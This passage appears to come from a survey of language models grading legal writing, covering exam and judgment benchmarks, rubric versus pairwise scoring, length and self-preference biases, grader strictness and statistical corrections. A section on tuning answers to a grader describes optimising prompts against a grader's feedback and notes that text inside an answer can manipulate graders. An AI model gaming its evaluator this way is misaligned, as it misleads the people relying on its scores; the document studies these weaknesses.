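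In criminal law, GPT-5 was off by at least two points in 58% of cases. Students had months to write those papers and could use any research materials, and their answers averaged 6,573 words, compared with 1,481 in public law. The rubric may also have been a worse fit, because a legal expert other than the instructor wrote it afterwards. Agreement between human markers wasn't reported for these papers, so it is unclear how far 0.599 falls below the agreement a second lawyer would reach. Each subject is represented by only one exam, so the gap may reflect differences between these two exams more than differences between criminal and public law.

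Other exam evidence is consistent with this. Al Zubaer and colleagues cite a study by Cope and colleagues, who used GPT-5 to grade 205 answers from four US law school exams. Its grades correlated with the professors' grades at up to 0.93 with a detailed rubric and up to 0.80 without explicit guidance.

In BenGER, the benchmark of German case solutions, the grader ranked solutions roughly as well as another reviewer would. Its marks correlated at 0.76 with the average of three reviewers who marked blind. Nagl reports an intraclass correlation of 0.63 for a single reviewer. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three then has a reliability of 0.84, and the marks of a fourth reviewer of the same quality should correlate with that average at about 0.73.

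That is a good result, but ROUGE reached 0.68 on BenGER just by counting shared words. Exam answers differ a lot in how many of the issues they cover, so a grader can rank them fairly well by checking which topics appear. This may partly explain why graders do so much better on student answers than GPT-4o did in Poland. The Polish judgments covered many of the expected topics in suitable language but applied the law wrongly. Many civil judgments written by current models are likely to do the same, so agreement on student exams probably overstates how well a grader would assess them.

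### Splitting the reasoning into smaller parts

A grader can also assess a text one statement at a time rather than as a whole. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* does this for answers to questions about contracts. The grader splits each answer into "legal data points", which are self-contained pieces of information, and checks them against the contract without a reference answer. It labels each point correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and labels as "missing" any important point the answer left out. Code then computes correctness as the share of correct points among the correct and incorrect ones. Relevance is an F1 score in which irrelevant points lower precision and missing points lower recall.

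In an example about payment terms, the answer makes two correct points and one irrelevant one, and omits that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. It therefore scores 1 for correctness and 0.67 each for precision, recall and relevance.

The researchers compared these scores with lawyers' ratings on their own set of contract questions and on a sample from LegalBench, a public benchmark:

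| Score | Correlation, own data | Correlation, LegalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.259 | 0.700 |
| Relevance | 0.370 | 0.354 |

None of the other methods the researchers tested exceeded 0.25 on either score, so the splitting seems to help. But only one of the four correlations is high, and it comes from a set of 170 answers to which the researchers had added 20 that were deliberately wrong or partly wrong. Such errors may be easier to find than those a model makes on its own. On the researchers' own data, the correctness scores matched the lawyers' ratings 95% of the time after rounding to the same scale, despite a correlation of 0.259. More than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so a grader that approved everything would have matched the ratings almost as often.

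Lawyers also agreed with each other more about correctness when they labelled the separate points in an answer instead of rating the whole answer. Their agreement on 150 answers rose from 77% to 88%, while their agreement on relevance hardly changed, from 53% to 54%. Lawyers can often check whether a statement is true by looking at the contract, but whether it belongs in the answer depends on what they think the client needs.

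In *PLAWBENCH*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the grading standard into separate criteria instead of dividing the answer into parts. Their benchmark has 850 questions about legal consultations, case analysis and document drafting, with about 12,500 expert-designed criteria, or roughly 15 per question. The grader checks each answer against that question's criteria. None of the ten models they tested performed strongly. Shi and colleagues describe their grader as aligned with expert judgments.

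These two approaches are good at finding different errors. A list of expected points makes omissions easy to find, but it may not cover an invented article, which the list's author could not foresee. A grader that splits the answer into statements has to consider each one, including the invented article, but it must notice omissions without the help of a list.

Neither approach is well suited to checking how the statements fit together. Suppose a candidate judgment in the loan case contains these four statements:

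- The lender had six months to sue the guarantor.
- The six months ended on 1 March.
- The lender sued on 20 March.
- The guarantor is therefore liable.

The first three statements are correct and the last is wrong, so the correctness score is 0.75. A lawyer would probably give this reason no credit, because the first three statements lead to the opposite conclusion. One wrong statement in a contract summary often leaves the others useful, but a judgment's reasons have to support its orders.

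### Reasoning about real court cases

The studies so far test graders on exams or questions about contracts. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) uses real cases from the European Court of Human Rights, in which individuals or organisations complained that a state had violated their freedom of expression. These are not civil disputes, but the task is similar, because a model receives the facts and has to explain and predict the court's decision.

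GPT-5.4 wrote its reasoning under three different prompts. One gave it little guidance, another set out the court's method step by step, and the third had the model derive the method from the court's official guide. Three senior law students trained in this area compared the reasoning with the court's own. They scored how fully it carried out each of four steps, from 0 for a missing step to 5. Three other models graded it under the same protocol:

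| Prompt | Students' average | Graders' average | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little guidance | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82% |
| Step-by-step method | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77% |
| Method from the official guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77% |

The students and the graders ranked the three prompts in the same order, and their averages were less than 0.4 points apart. But Raina and colleagues found that the graders' scores aligned only weakly with the students', even though the graders were consistent with each other. Errors in both directions can cancel out in an average, so a researcher could correctly identify the best prompt even if many of the scores for individual cases are wrong.

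Another reason to assess reasoning separately is that accuracy on outcomes is a poor substitute for grading it. The prompt that produced the best reasoning got 77% of the outcomes right, no better than always answering "violation". The prompt with the lowest reasoning scores got one more case right. With only 22 cases, this doesn't show that better reasoning leads to worse predictions.

A difference in tasks may explain why the alignment was weak here when Hu and colleagues found a kappa of 0.70 for matching reasons in Chinese judgments. Their grader only had to decide whether two short reasons had the same legal meaning. Rating how fully a model carried out a proportionality analysis is a broader question with more room for disagreement, and the three students may not have agreed closely with each other.

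### Scoring with a rubric or comparing in pairs

An assessor can read two texts and choose the better one instead of scoring each separately. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built AppellateGen) compared this method with rubric scoring. The study involved 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks from US commercial practice, such as drafting a reply to a motion or summarising a merger agreement's restrictions for a client.

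For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote texts at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompts specified how much analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance each text should show. The lawyers either scored one text from each level against an expert rubric or compared the same kinds of texts in pairs. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

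The researchers pooled the lawyers' assessments for each task and checked whether the resulting order matched the intended one. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for the comparisons and 0.150 for the rubric scores. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for scoring a text.

For individual assessments, the difference is much smaller. The lawyers preferred the text from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons, while the rubric gave it the higher score in 54.2% of cases, counting ties as half. Pooling explains how 66.9% can lead to a correlation above 0.9. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison had a 66.9% chance of being right and the errors were independent, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. A researcher who collects only one comparison per pair should expect accuracy closer to 66.9%.

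All eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested also recovered the intended order better when they compared pairs than when they scored texts with a rubric. But their rankings still differed considerably from the lawyers'. GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with the lawyers' at 0.375 for pairs and 0.200 for rubric scores. Its rubric scores recovered the intended order less well because it deducted points from the better texts, offsetting the extra points they had earned. When the researchers removed all deductions, GPT-5.4 recovered the order substantially better, while the lawyers' results hardly changed.

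The intended order is a questionable standard because it reflects the quality requested in the prompt, not the actual quality of each text. An experienced attorney considered the differences realistic, but GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" to "good" texts in only 69 of 100 test comparisons. The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together. A real legal text is more likely to be strong in some and weak in others, which makes it harder to choose the better text.

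Length is a bigger problem, because the higher-level text was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. A lawyer who always chose the longer text would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker texts to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 of their comparisons, and the share in which they preferred the excellent text fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers estimate that length was associated with about two thirds of the original advantage over chance. This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer text may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have improved the weaker texts.

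The rubrics may also have been a poor fit for the experiment. Legal experts had written them before the researchers created the three levels, and the lawyers gave texts from different levels the same points on about three quarters of the criteria. For example, all three texts can meet a criterion that requires a memo to mention a filing deadline, even if only one explains the consequences of missing it. The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 is therefore good evidence that these rubrics missed the differences the prompts created, but weaker evidence that pairwise comparison would be better at finding a misapplied statute, because the researchers did not vary whether the texts applied statutes correctly.

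### What criteria written for the case can add

Ranking civil judgments is often not enough, because the better of two judgments may still be unacceptable. In Poland, the committee would presumably have preferred GPT-4.1's judgment to Bielik's, but it failed both. This is one reason to grade against criteria even if comparing pairs gives a more reliable ranking. Nagl cites the results of Yang and colleagues but still recommends rubrics as the default, because a reader can check how the grader applied each criterion and challenge the mark.

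Criteria help more when they specify the reasoning a judgment must contain. In the loan case, one criterion might be "finds that the lender sued the guarantor too late". A candidate judgment could satisfy it while citing an article that does not exist. A better criterion would name the provision, the time limit and the two dates, and require the judgment to connect them. It could also state that citing an invented provision earns no points on this criterion, or fails the whole judgment. The grader would then have less to infer, and a lawyer could check its decision in a few minutes.

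Even a criterion this precise does not give the grader legal knowledge it lacks. GPT-4o had a rubric and a sample solution for the German criminal-law papers and still agreed with the expert only slightly more often than chance. The criterion can also be too narrow. Suppose a candidate judgment dismisses the claim against the guarantor because the guarantor never signed the contract. If the facts support this, it may be a good reason, but it would earn no credit under a criterion about the time limit. The rubric's author would have to foresee this argument or let the grader refer it to a lawyer.

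Such criteria also take a lot of work to write, because they have to be specific to each case. At PLawBench's rate of about 15 criteria per question, the 1,650 civil judgments in ChJGBench would need more than 24,000.

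## What besides the law moves a grader's score?

Two candidate judgments with the same orders and equally good reasons can get different scores, because graders respond to the length of a text and to which model wrote it, and because some graders are stricter than others. Researchers have measured most of these effects on medical answers and school essays, so the effects may be larger or smaller for civil judgments.

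### Length and polish

Longer answers may deserve part of their advantage, because they have more chances to mention whatever the grader is looking for. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising physicians and then grade all the answers. For the same question and grader, and after adjusting for which model wrote the answer and where it stood in the list, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight, and its rubric score was 0.59 points higher, on criteria that run from 0 to 5. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear how much of this advantage the longer answers deserved. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which long answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

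The legal evidence is more limited. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions given to models that answer law-exam questions, then examined the ten questions where scores rose most. All the improved answers were longer. The graders sometimes remarked on the wordiness but did not deduct points for it. The new answers also contained better legal analysis, so length alone may not explain the higher scores.

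Extra length in a civil judgment is mostly in the reasoning. Suppose Candidate B in the loan case, which wrongly makes the guarantor liable, comes in two versions. One has a page of reasoning, and the other adds three pages that restate the parties' arguments. The guarantor owes 108,000 in both. If a whole-judgment grader gives the longer version a higher mark for amounts, only the length can explain the difference.

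Good presentation can raise the marks for other qualities in a similar way. Researchers call this a halo effect, in which an assessor's overall impression pulls the separate marks together. For example, a grader could give a well-organised judgment a good mark for amounts even though the sum is wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested a remedy on Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which have five separate marks. Asking for each mark in its own request roughly halved the halo in a group of cheaper models (the median correlation between marks, beyond what the essays' quality explained, fell from 0.31 to 0.16). Human markers show halo too, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models showed more of it.

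To test whether length affects a grader's score, Nagl proposes padding a real answer without adding legal content and checking that the score does not rise. This would detect a bias toward longer answers but not correct it. Extract-and-compare should give some protection, because restating an argument does not change the sums that code compares.

### Preference for familiar text

A grader that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or it may have written the best answer. To tell which, researchers have to give the same answers to other graders.

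Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open models and general questions. Each family's grader compared answers from its own family with answers from the others, but no model graded its own answers. The Qwen grader favoured Qwen answers 62.0% of the time, counting ties as half, while the other three graders favoured them 54.4% of the time. For Yi, a weaker family, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. Both graders therefore favoured their own family 7.6 percentage points more often than the other graders did. Across the four families, this gap ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing how often each grader favoured its own family with how often it favoured the others would have made the Qwen grader look heavily biased and the Yi grader unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better.

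Familiarity could plausibly explain why graders prefer text from their own model family. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and by this measure, text from the grader's own family was about twice as predictable to it. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. This correlation doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

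Ansari and colleagues measured how much graders favor their own text. On average, a grader ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven graders did. All eight graders ranked their own answers higher, but the effect ranged from 0.32 positions for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hiding the authors' names did very little to reduce self-preference. The main test hid them, and when Ansari and colleagues revealed them on 200 questions, the effect fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Removing the rubric made almost no difference either (1.26 positions). More concrete criteria may help. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports comparatively little bias on health-related criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify than most. By the same logic, a grader should have less room to favour its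 own text when it checks whether a judgment orders the borrower to pay 108,000 than when it rates how persuasive the reasoning is. The same paper also found large differences between model families. One small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for their own family.

The closest legal evidence on self-preference comes from *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 74 questions, including eight that require a civil judgment, from Brazilian exams for future judges. Four models graded the answers of 23 models, including their own, against the official rubrics and without seeing names. The mark each grader gave itself differed from the average mark given by the other three by between −0.29 and +0.62 on a ten-point scale. Pires and colleagues attribute these differences to general leniency, because the grader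 with the highest figure, Gemini 3 Pro, also gave 19 of the 23 models the highest mark they received from any grader.

Their published marks allow a further check. If a grader is simply lenient, it should be about as generous to other strong models as to itself. The table shows how far each grader's marks were from the average of the other three, first for its own answers and then for the four other models in the top five:

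| Grader | Own answers | Other top-five models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.22 | −0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.25 | +0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.62 | +0.63 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | −0.29 | −0.41 |

Leniency fully explains Gemini 3 Pro's high marks for itself. GPT-5.1 marked its own answers lower than the other graders did, but it was stricter with its closest competitors by about another half a point, which may be a mild self-preference. It could also be chance, since GPT-5.1 was only 0.33 points stricter than the other graders on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in sixth place. Ansari and colleagues found a clearer example of how a grader can favor its own answers while giving them lower marks than other graders do. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other graders did but ranked them 2.22 positions higher.

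### A simulated court that graded itself

Self-preference is a concern in the civil court simulation by Chen and colleagues. In its main version, Kimi-K2.5 played the court, summarised the earlier stages of the trial, and wrote the judgment. The same model then graded that judgment against the real one, using the weighted formula described earlier. Chen and colleagues report no human check of the grades.

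They also had DeepSeek and GLM models play the court. Each of the three models wrote judgments for the same 100 cases, once directly from the facts and once after a simulated trial. Kimi graded all of them:

| Model playing the court | From the facts | After a simulated trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 5.11 | 5.19 | +0.08 |
| DeepSeek | 4.68 | 5.03 | +0.35 |
| GLM | 4.98 | 5.31 | +0.33 |

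Kimi gave its own judgments the highest score when they were written from the facts, but it gave GLM's the highest score after the simulated trials. In a separate test on 30 cases, with Qwen3-32B in all the other roles, GLM-5 and a large Qwen3.5 model both scored 5.39 as the court, and Kimi scored 4.88. If Kimi favours its own judgments, the effect is too weak to put them first every time.

The graders could still be scoring their own judgments too high. In the medical test, both Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers first, but they ranked them higher than the other graders did. If Kimi's judgments deserved 4.7 and Kimi gave them 5.19, the table above would look the same.

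A constant preference for its own text would not change Kimi's gain from simulation. Kimi wrote both sets of judgments in the first row, so the preference would raise 5.11 and 5.19 equally. Its smaller gain is therefore not evidence for or against self-preference. A preference could distort the gains only if the simulation made the judgments more or less like Kimi's usual writing. For example, if Kimi also summarised the trials for DeepSeek and GLM, their judgments may have picked up some of its phrasing.

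Kimi's own gain is also too small to show much about simulation. Nearly all of it comes from the mark for liable parties, which rose from 5.44 to 5.86, while the mark for the conclusion fell slightly. Chen and colleagues report averages without margins of error, so a difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance.

A second grader from a different model family could largely settle whether Kimi favors its own judgments. Suppose it scored the judgments written after simulated trials, and gave Kimi's 4.60 and GLM's 5.20. It would be 0.59 points stricter than Kimi on Kimi's judgments but only 0.11 points stricter on GLM's, and the difference of 0.48 would point to self-preference. If it gave them 4.90 and 5.02 instead, it would be 0.29 points stricter on both, which is just a difference in strictness.

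Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of graders from several model families. But Awuni and colleagues found that changing which families were on a panel altered 18.5% of pairwise results, compared with a balanced panel. Averaging reduces the effect of each grader's preference but does not remove it, so it would be safer to leave a model's own family out when grading its judgments.

### Strict and lenient graders

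Two graders can rank the same texts almost identically but give them different scores. Sunkavalli had twelve models mark 977 of the Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest 189 points below. Their correlations with the human marks were similar (0.47 to 0.56).

The graders in *Magis-Bench* differed in the same way. They ranked the 23 models almost identically, but GPT-5.1 gave Claude 4.5 Opus's answers an average of 5.89 and Gemini 3 Pro gave them 6.97. With a pass mark of 6, Claude would pass only with Gemini's scores.

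The wording of the instructions can also matter. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the order of the graders from strict to lenient hardly changed for Portuguese essays (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.89) but changed considerably for English essays (0.56). A grader chosen because it was moderate with one prompt may therefore no longer be moderate after a small rewrite of that prompt.

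*Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025) gave the models grading Brazilian bar exams several lenient instructions, including that they could give partial credit for incomplete reasoning and should try not to penalise superfluous citations. Human examiners had given one civil-law candidate 6.10 out of 10, just above the pass mark of 6, while the three models gave the same script between 7.45 and 7.75. The prompt may have contributed to the higher scores, but the study did not test a stricter version. The overscoring was also inconsistent, since one of the models, o1, matched the human total on another script and was 0.2 points below it on a third.

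With civil judgments, strictness matters most when the grader has to choose between neighbouring labels. For example, Candidate A's third reason could be "partially equivalent" or "not equivalent" to the court's, and a prompt that encourages partial credit would probably lead a grader to choose "partially equivalent".

The best-tested remedy is to have people mark a sample and correct the grader's scores by their average deviation from the human marks. With 100 human-marked essays, this reduced the graders' typical error from 191 points to 160, and with only ten it fell to 167. For one very strict grader and a pass mark of 600, Sunkavalli found that the correction cut false fails from 56% of all essays to 10% but raised false passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. A single correction can't fix a grader whose strictness varies with the quality of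 the text. On two of four sets of English essays, the models were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, and on another set they were harsher on the weak ones.

### Tuning answers to a grader

A grader's strictness can also affect the texts it marks if developers use its feedback to improve them. Elganayni and colleagues tested this with questions from the Swiss law-exam benchmark LEXam. They gave the same grading prompt to a more lenient grader, Qwen3-32B, and a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. Four models answered the questions. Over six rounds, each model examined answers that had scored worse than before and rewrote its own instructions to fix the problems, but the model itself did not change. The researchers then tested the final instructions on 2,541 new questions, using both graders.

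Instructions tuned to the strict grader transferred worse. The table shows how many points, out of 100, each model gained when the other grader marked its answers:

| Answering model | Tuned to lenient, marked by strict | Tuned to strict, marked by lenient |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +7.17 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.50 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.92 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +12.06 | +5.77 |

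This comparison is slightly unfair, because the lenient grader's marks started higher and had less room to improve. But the result holds when the same grader marks both sets. The instructions tuned to the lenient grader did better for three of the four models under the strict grader and for all four under the lenient one.

The instructions suggest why. The strict grader's feedback mostly led to prohibitions, some tied to particular questions, such as a rule about how to treat the taxation of one type of partnership. The lenient grader's feedback led to general outlines for legal analysis, which are useful for almost any question.

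The study has only one strict and one lenient grader, and they differ in size and family as well as strictness. The lenient grader was one of the answering models. Its preference for its own text may have influenced the tuning, but it cannot have directly raised the marks in the first column, because DeepSeek-V3 gave those. Elganayni and colleagues also tried tuning Qwen3-32B's instructions to the lowest mark from three graders. This worked poorly, as its score rose by 0.99 points with the lenient grader but fell by 0.78 with the strict one.

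If a benchmark for civil judgments publishes its grader and prompt, developers can tune their models' instructions in the same way. Some of the resulting improvement may be real, but marks from the grader used for tuning cannot show how much. A different grader should mark the final judgments, and lawyers should check a sample. Text inside an answer can also manipulate a grader, and Nagl concludes that no rubric-based grader is yet robust to this.

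### Repeated runs and new versions

A grader can give the same text different marks on different runs, mainly because language models usually choose each word partly at random. In Sunkavalli's test, differences between runs accounted for 7.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 16.7% for differences in strictness between graders. Setting the temperature to 0, as Chen and colleagues did, removes much of the variation between runs. Averaging runs also helps, though nine of the twelve graders were consistent enough after one run, and the other three after two.

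Averaging repeated marks makes a score more stable but not more accurate. If a grader is 189 points too strict, the average of ten of its marks will be too. For civil judgments, repeated runs may be more useful for finding doubtful cases. If a grader labels a judgment "upheld" twice and "partially upheld" once, a lawyer should probably read the judgment.

Graders that compare two texts can also pick a different winner when the order is reversed. This happened with 55.4% of the pairs of answers in the test by Awuni and colleagues, who ran every comparison in both orders and counted contradictory results as ties. This method cancels out a preference for one position, but also discards any real preference the grader had between the answers in those pairs.

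A new version of the grader can cause much larger changes. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and strictness changed in all five. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points out of 1,000, while moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. The smallest change was 19 points. On a ten-point scale, 133 points would be 1.33, while Kimi gained 0.08 from a simulated trial. If a researcher graded last year's judgments with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with 4.6, the models that wrote them could appear to have become much worse at law.

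Researchers can avoid this by specifying an exact version, but only while the provider keeps it available. One of Sunkavalli's twelve graders became inaccessible partway through the study. A more dependable safeguard is having both versions mark the same fixed set of texts. With 20 essays, this would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change would need about 100 essays. On average, recalibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays removed almost all of the false 133-point decline.

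### Adding up the marks

Some older graders added marks up wrongly. In the bar-exam study, GPT-4o gave the parts of a criminal-law document marks that add up to 4.80 but reported a total of 4.60. On a labour-law document, it reported 3.50 instead of 3.70. It also gave 2.00 points for a question worth at most 1.25, apparently because it had marked both halves of the question instead of only the second. This brought the candidate's total to 10.35 out of 10.

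Pires and colleagues had no automatic check for such errors. After switching to o1 they saw none, though they did not check every total. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but there is no reason to have them do the sums. Nagl recommends having the grader give only the individual marks and using code to add them up. Code can also reject any mark above the maximum.

In the court simulation, the average marks give the reported totals to within 0.01 for all six sets of judgments, so arithmetic is not a concern there. For sums of money, the grader should likewise list the principal, interest and costs separately and leave the addition to code.

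## How much do grading errors distort a reported result?

Most benchmarks report one figure for each model, such as the share of its answers that the grader accepted. That figure reflects both the model's mistakes and the grader's, and readers can separate them only if people have checked some of the same answers. The larger tests on court judgments described earlier report overall agreement, but not how many texts the grader wrongly passed and how many it wrongly failed. Two studies of legal question answering report both numbers. They grade short answers about regulations and a constitution rather than judgments, but the arithmetic is the same for any grader that passes or fails a text.

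### From error rates to a wrong score

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected questions about South Korean fire-safety rules that the National Fire Agency had answered on a public petition portal. GPT-4o graded the models' answers, including its own, against the agency's official answers. To check the grader, two of the researchers rated GPT-4o's answers independently, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. This is how the grader's verdicts compared with theirs:

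| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% (false passes) |
| Grader rejects | 10.8% (false fails) | 27.1% |

Raw agreement is 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%. People accepted 72.0% of the answers and the grader accepted 62.1%, so they would agree by chance on 0.720 × 0.621 + 0.280 × 0.379 = 55.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74.

That would count as good agreement in most papers, yet the score the grader gives GPT-4o is almost ten points too low. There are twelve false fails for every false pass, so the errors don't cancel out. According to Chae and colleagues, the false fails mostly occurred when the official answer was brief and the model's answer was more detailed. The false passes were generic answers that left out something essential, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

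To predict what the same grader would do to another score, one needs its error rates as shares of the right and wrong answers, not of all answers. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, here 61.2/72.0 = 85.0%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 27.1/28.0 = 96.8%. The grader's score then follows from the true one:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

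With the fire-safety figures, this is 0.720 × 0.850 + 0.280 × 0.032 = 0.621. Solving for the true rate gives the correction formula:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected score is (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.850 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589/0.818, or 72.0%. The formula must return the right answer here, because the error rates come from the same answers as the score. It becomes useful when people have checked only a sample and the grader has marked the rest. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade.

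Chae and colleagues also report the grader's scores for GPT-4o with different amounts of legal text to work from. If the error rates above held in all three settings, the corrected scores would be:

| What GPT-4o received | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 24.5% | 26.0% |
| Five automatically retrieved documents | 44.0% | 49.9% |
| The relevant provisions | 59.0% | 68.2% |

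The correction grows from 1.5 points to more than nine because a strict grader wrongly rejects more answers when more of them are right. Correcting for this raises the benefit of having the relevant provisions from 34 points to 42.

The same grader can overstate one model's score and understate another's. False passes and false fails cancel out when the true pass rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). Below that point the grader's score is too high, and above it the score is too low. The balance point is about 18% for the fire-safety grader. It is 75% in an example from Lee and colleagues, where the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. That grader's score would be too high for a model that is right 60% of the time and too low for one that is right 90% of the time.

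A grader that makes many errors can still produce an almost correct total if it wrongly accepts about as many answers as it wrongly rejects. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested graders on questions about solar-cell research, where code could calculate every correct answer from a database. Claude Opus 5.5's grades put one system's accuracy at 52.2%, close to the true figure of 52.6%. But it had accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 24.2% of the right ones, so about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. In this test, the grader saw the material behind each answer but not the correct answer. When it had the correct answers, it agreed with the calculated verdicts 99.4% of the time across all six systems.

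### How a lopsided sample flatters a grader

The second legal study shows how grading errors affect a result when nearly all the answers are right. *LEGAL-UQA* (Faisal, Yousaf and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark since updated with newer models, tested nine models on 124 questions in Urdu about Pakistan's constitution and gave them the relevant passage for each question. Two proficient Urdu speakers with limited legal expertise graded each answer, and a third settled their disagreements. The model grader was JEV, which returns a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a pass.

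| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 958 | 12 |
| Grader rejects | 109 | 37 |

The grader agreed with people on 995 of the 1,116 answers, or 89.2%, slightly higher than the fire-safety grader's 88.3%. But people accepted 1,067 of the answers, so a grader that accepted every answer would have agreed with them 95.6% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is only 0.34.

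The grader still has some value, since it caught 37 of the 49 wrong answers and accepting everything would catch none. It accepted 89.8% of right answers (its sensitivity) and rejected 75.5% of wrong ones (its specificity). If half of the answers had been wrong and these two rates had stayed the same, raw agreement would have fallen to 83% but kappa would have risen to 0.65, even though the grader would be no better or worse. Because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, a kappa from one benchmark can't be used to predict how a grader will do on another with a different mix.

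The mix also affects how reliable a single verdict is. This grader was right almost 99% of the time when it accepted an answer, but people disagreed with 109 of its 146 rejections, or about three in four. A researcher who used the rejections to study the models' legal mistakes would therefore be reading mostly correct answers.

Some of those false fails came from flaws in the reference answer. On a question about the right to appeal, the reference left out a route that the constitution allows. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both included that route, and people gave them full credit. The grader rejected both answers, even though it had the constitutional passage. Its instructions may have contributed, since they described the reference as written by a human expert when a language model had generated it.

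The pass mark also affects agreement. When Faisal and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.2, agreement rose to 96.2% and kappa to 0.58. They chose that mark because it gave the best kappa on these answers, so it would probably do less well on new answers.

The same problem is likely to arise in civil judgments with strong models on easy cases, so readers need the counts in all four cells, or at least both error rates.

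### How little a small check can establish

Several of the checks described earlier used only 50 cases or 50 pairs of items. If a grader agrees with a lawyer on 45 of 50 judgments, the observed agreement is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The grader could plausibly be wrong as rarely as once in 25 judgments or as often as once in five.

This interval uses Wilson's method, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small samples, along with Bayesian intervals. The more common method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and would give 82% to 98%. It fails if the grader agrees on all 50, because the standard error is then zero and the interval is a single point at 100%. Wilson's interval in that case runs from 93% to 100%. In the paper's simulations, the common method's 95% intervals contained the true value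 only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 items.

The uncertainty about each error rate is even larger, because sensitivity is estimated from only the right answers and specificity from only the wrong ones. If ten of the 50 judgments are wrong and the grader catches eight, the interval for its specificity runs from 49% to 94%. Even in LEGAL-UQA, only 49 of the 1,116 checked answers were wrong. The grader caught 37 of them, which gives an interval of 62% to 85%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes the answers are independent, but the nine models answered the same questions.

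These errors carry over into the corrected score. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for both the answers the grader marked and the sample that people checked. In one of their examples, about 200 checked answers make the interval narrower than ten points, but only with a corrected score of zero, where the interval is cut off on one side. With the same error rates and 200 checked answers, their formula corrects a measured score of 50% to 33%, and the interval is about 21 points wide even if the grader marks an unlimited number of answers.

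### Correcting a score with a human-checked sample

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative to the correction formula. It subtracts the grader's average from the human average on the checked sample and adds the difference to the grader's average on the full set, so it does not need the two error rates.

Suppose a grader marks 2,000 candidate judgments and accepts 60% of them. Lawyers check a random 200 of these and accept 68%, where the grader accepted 59%. The grader was nine points too strict on the sample, so the estimate for the full set is 60 + 9 = 69%. Sunkavalli's correction of essay marks, described earlier, works in much the same way.

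A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the grader:

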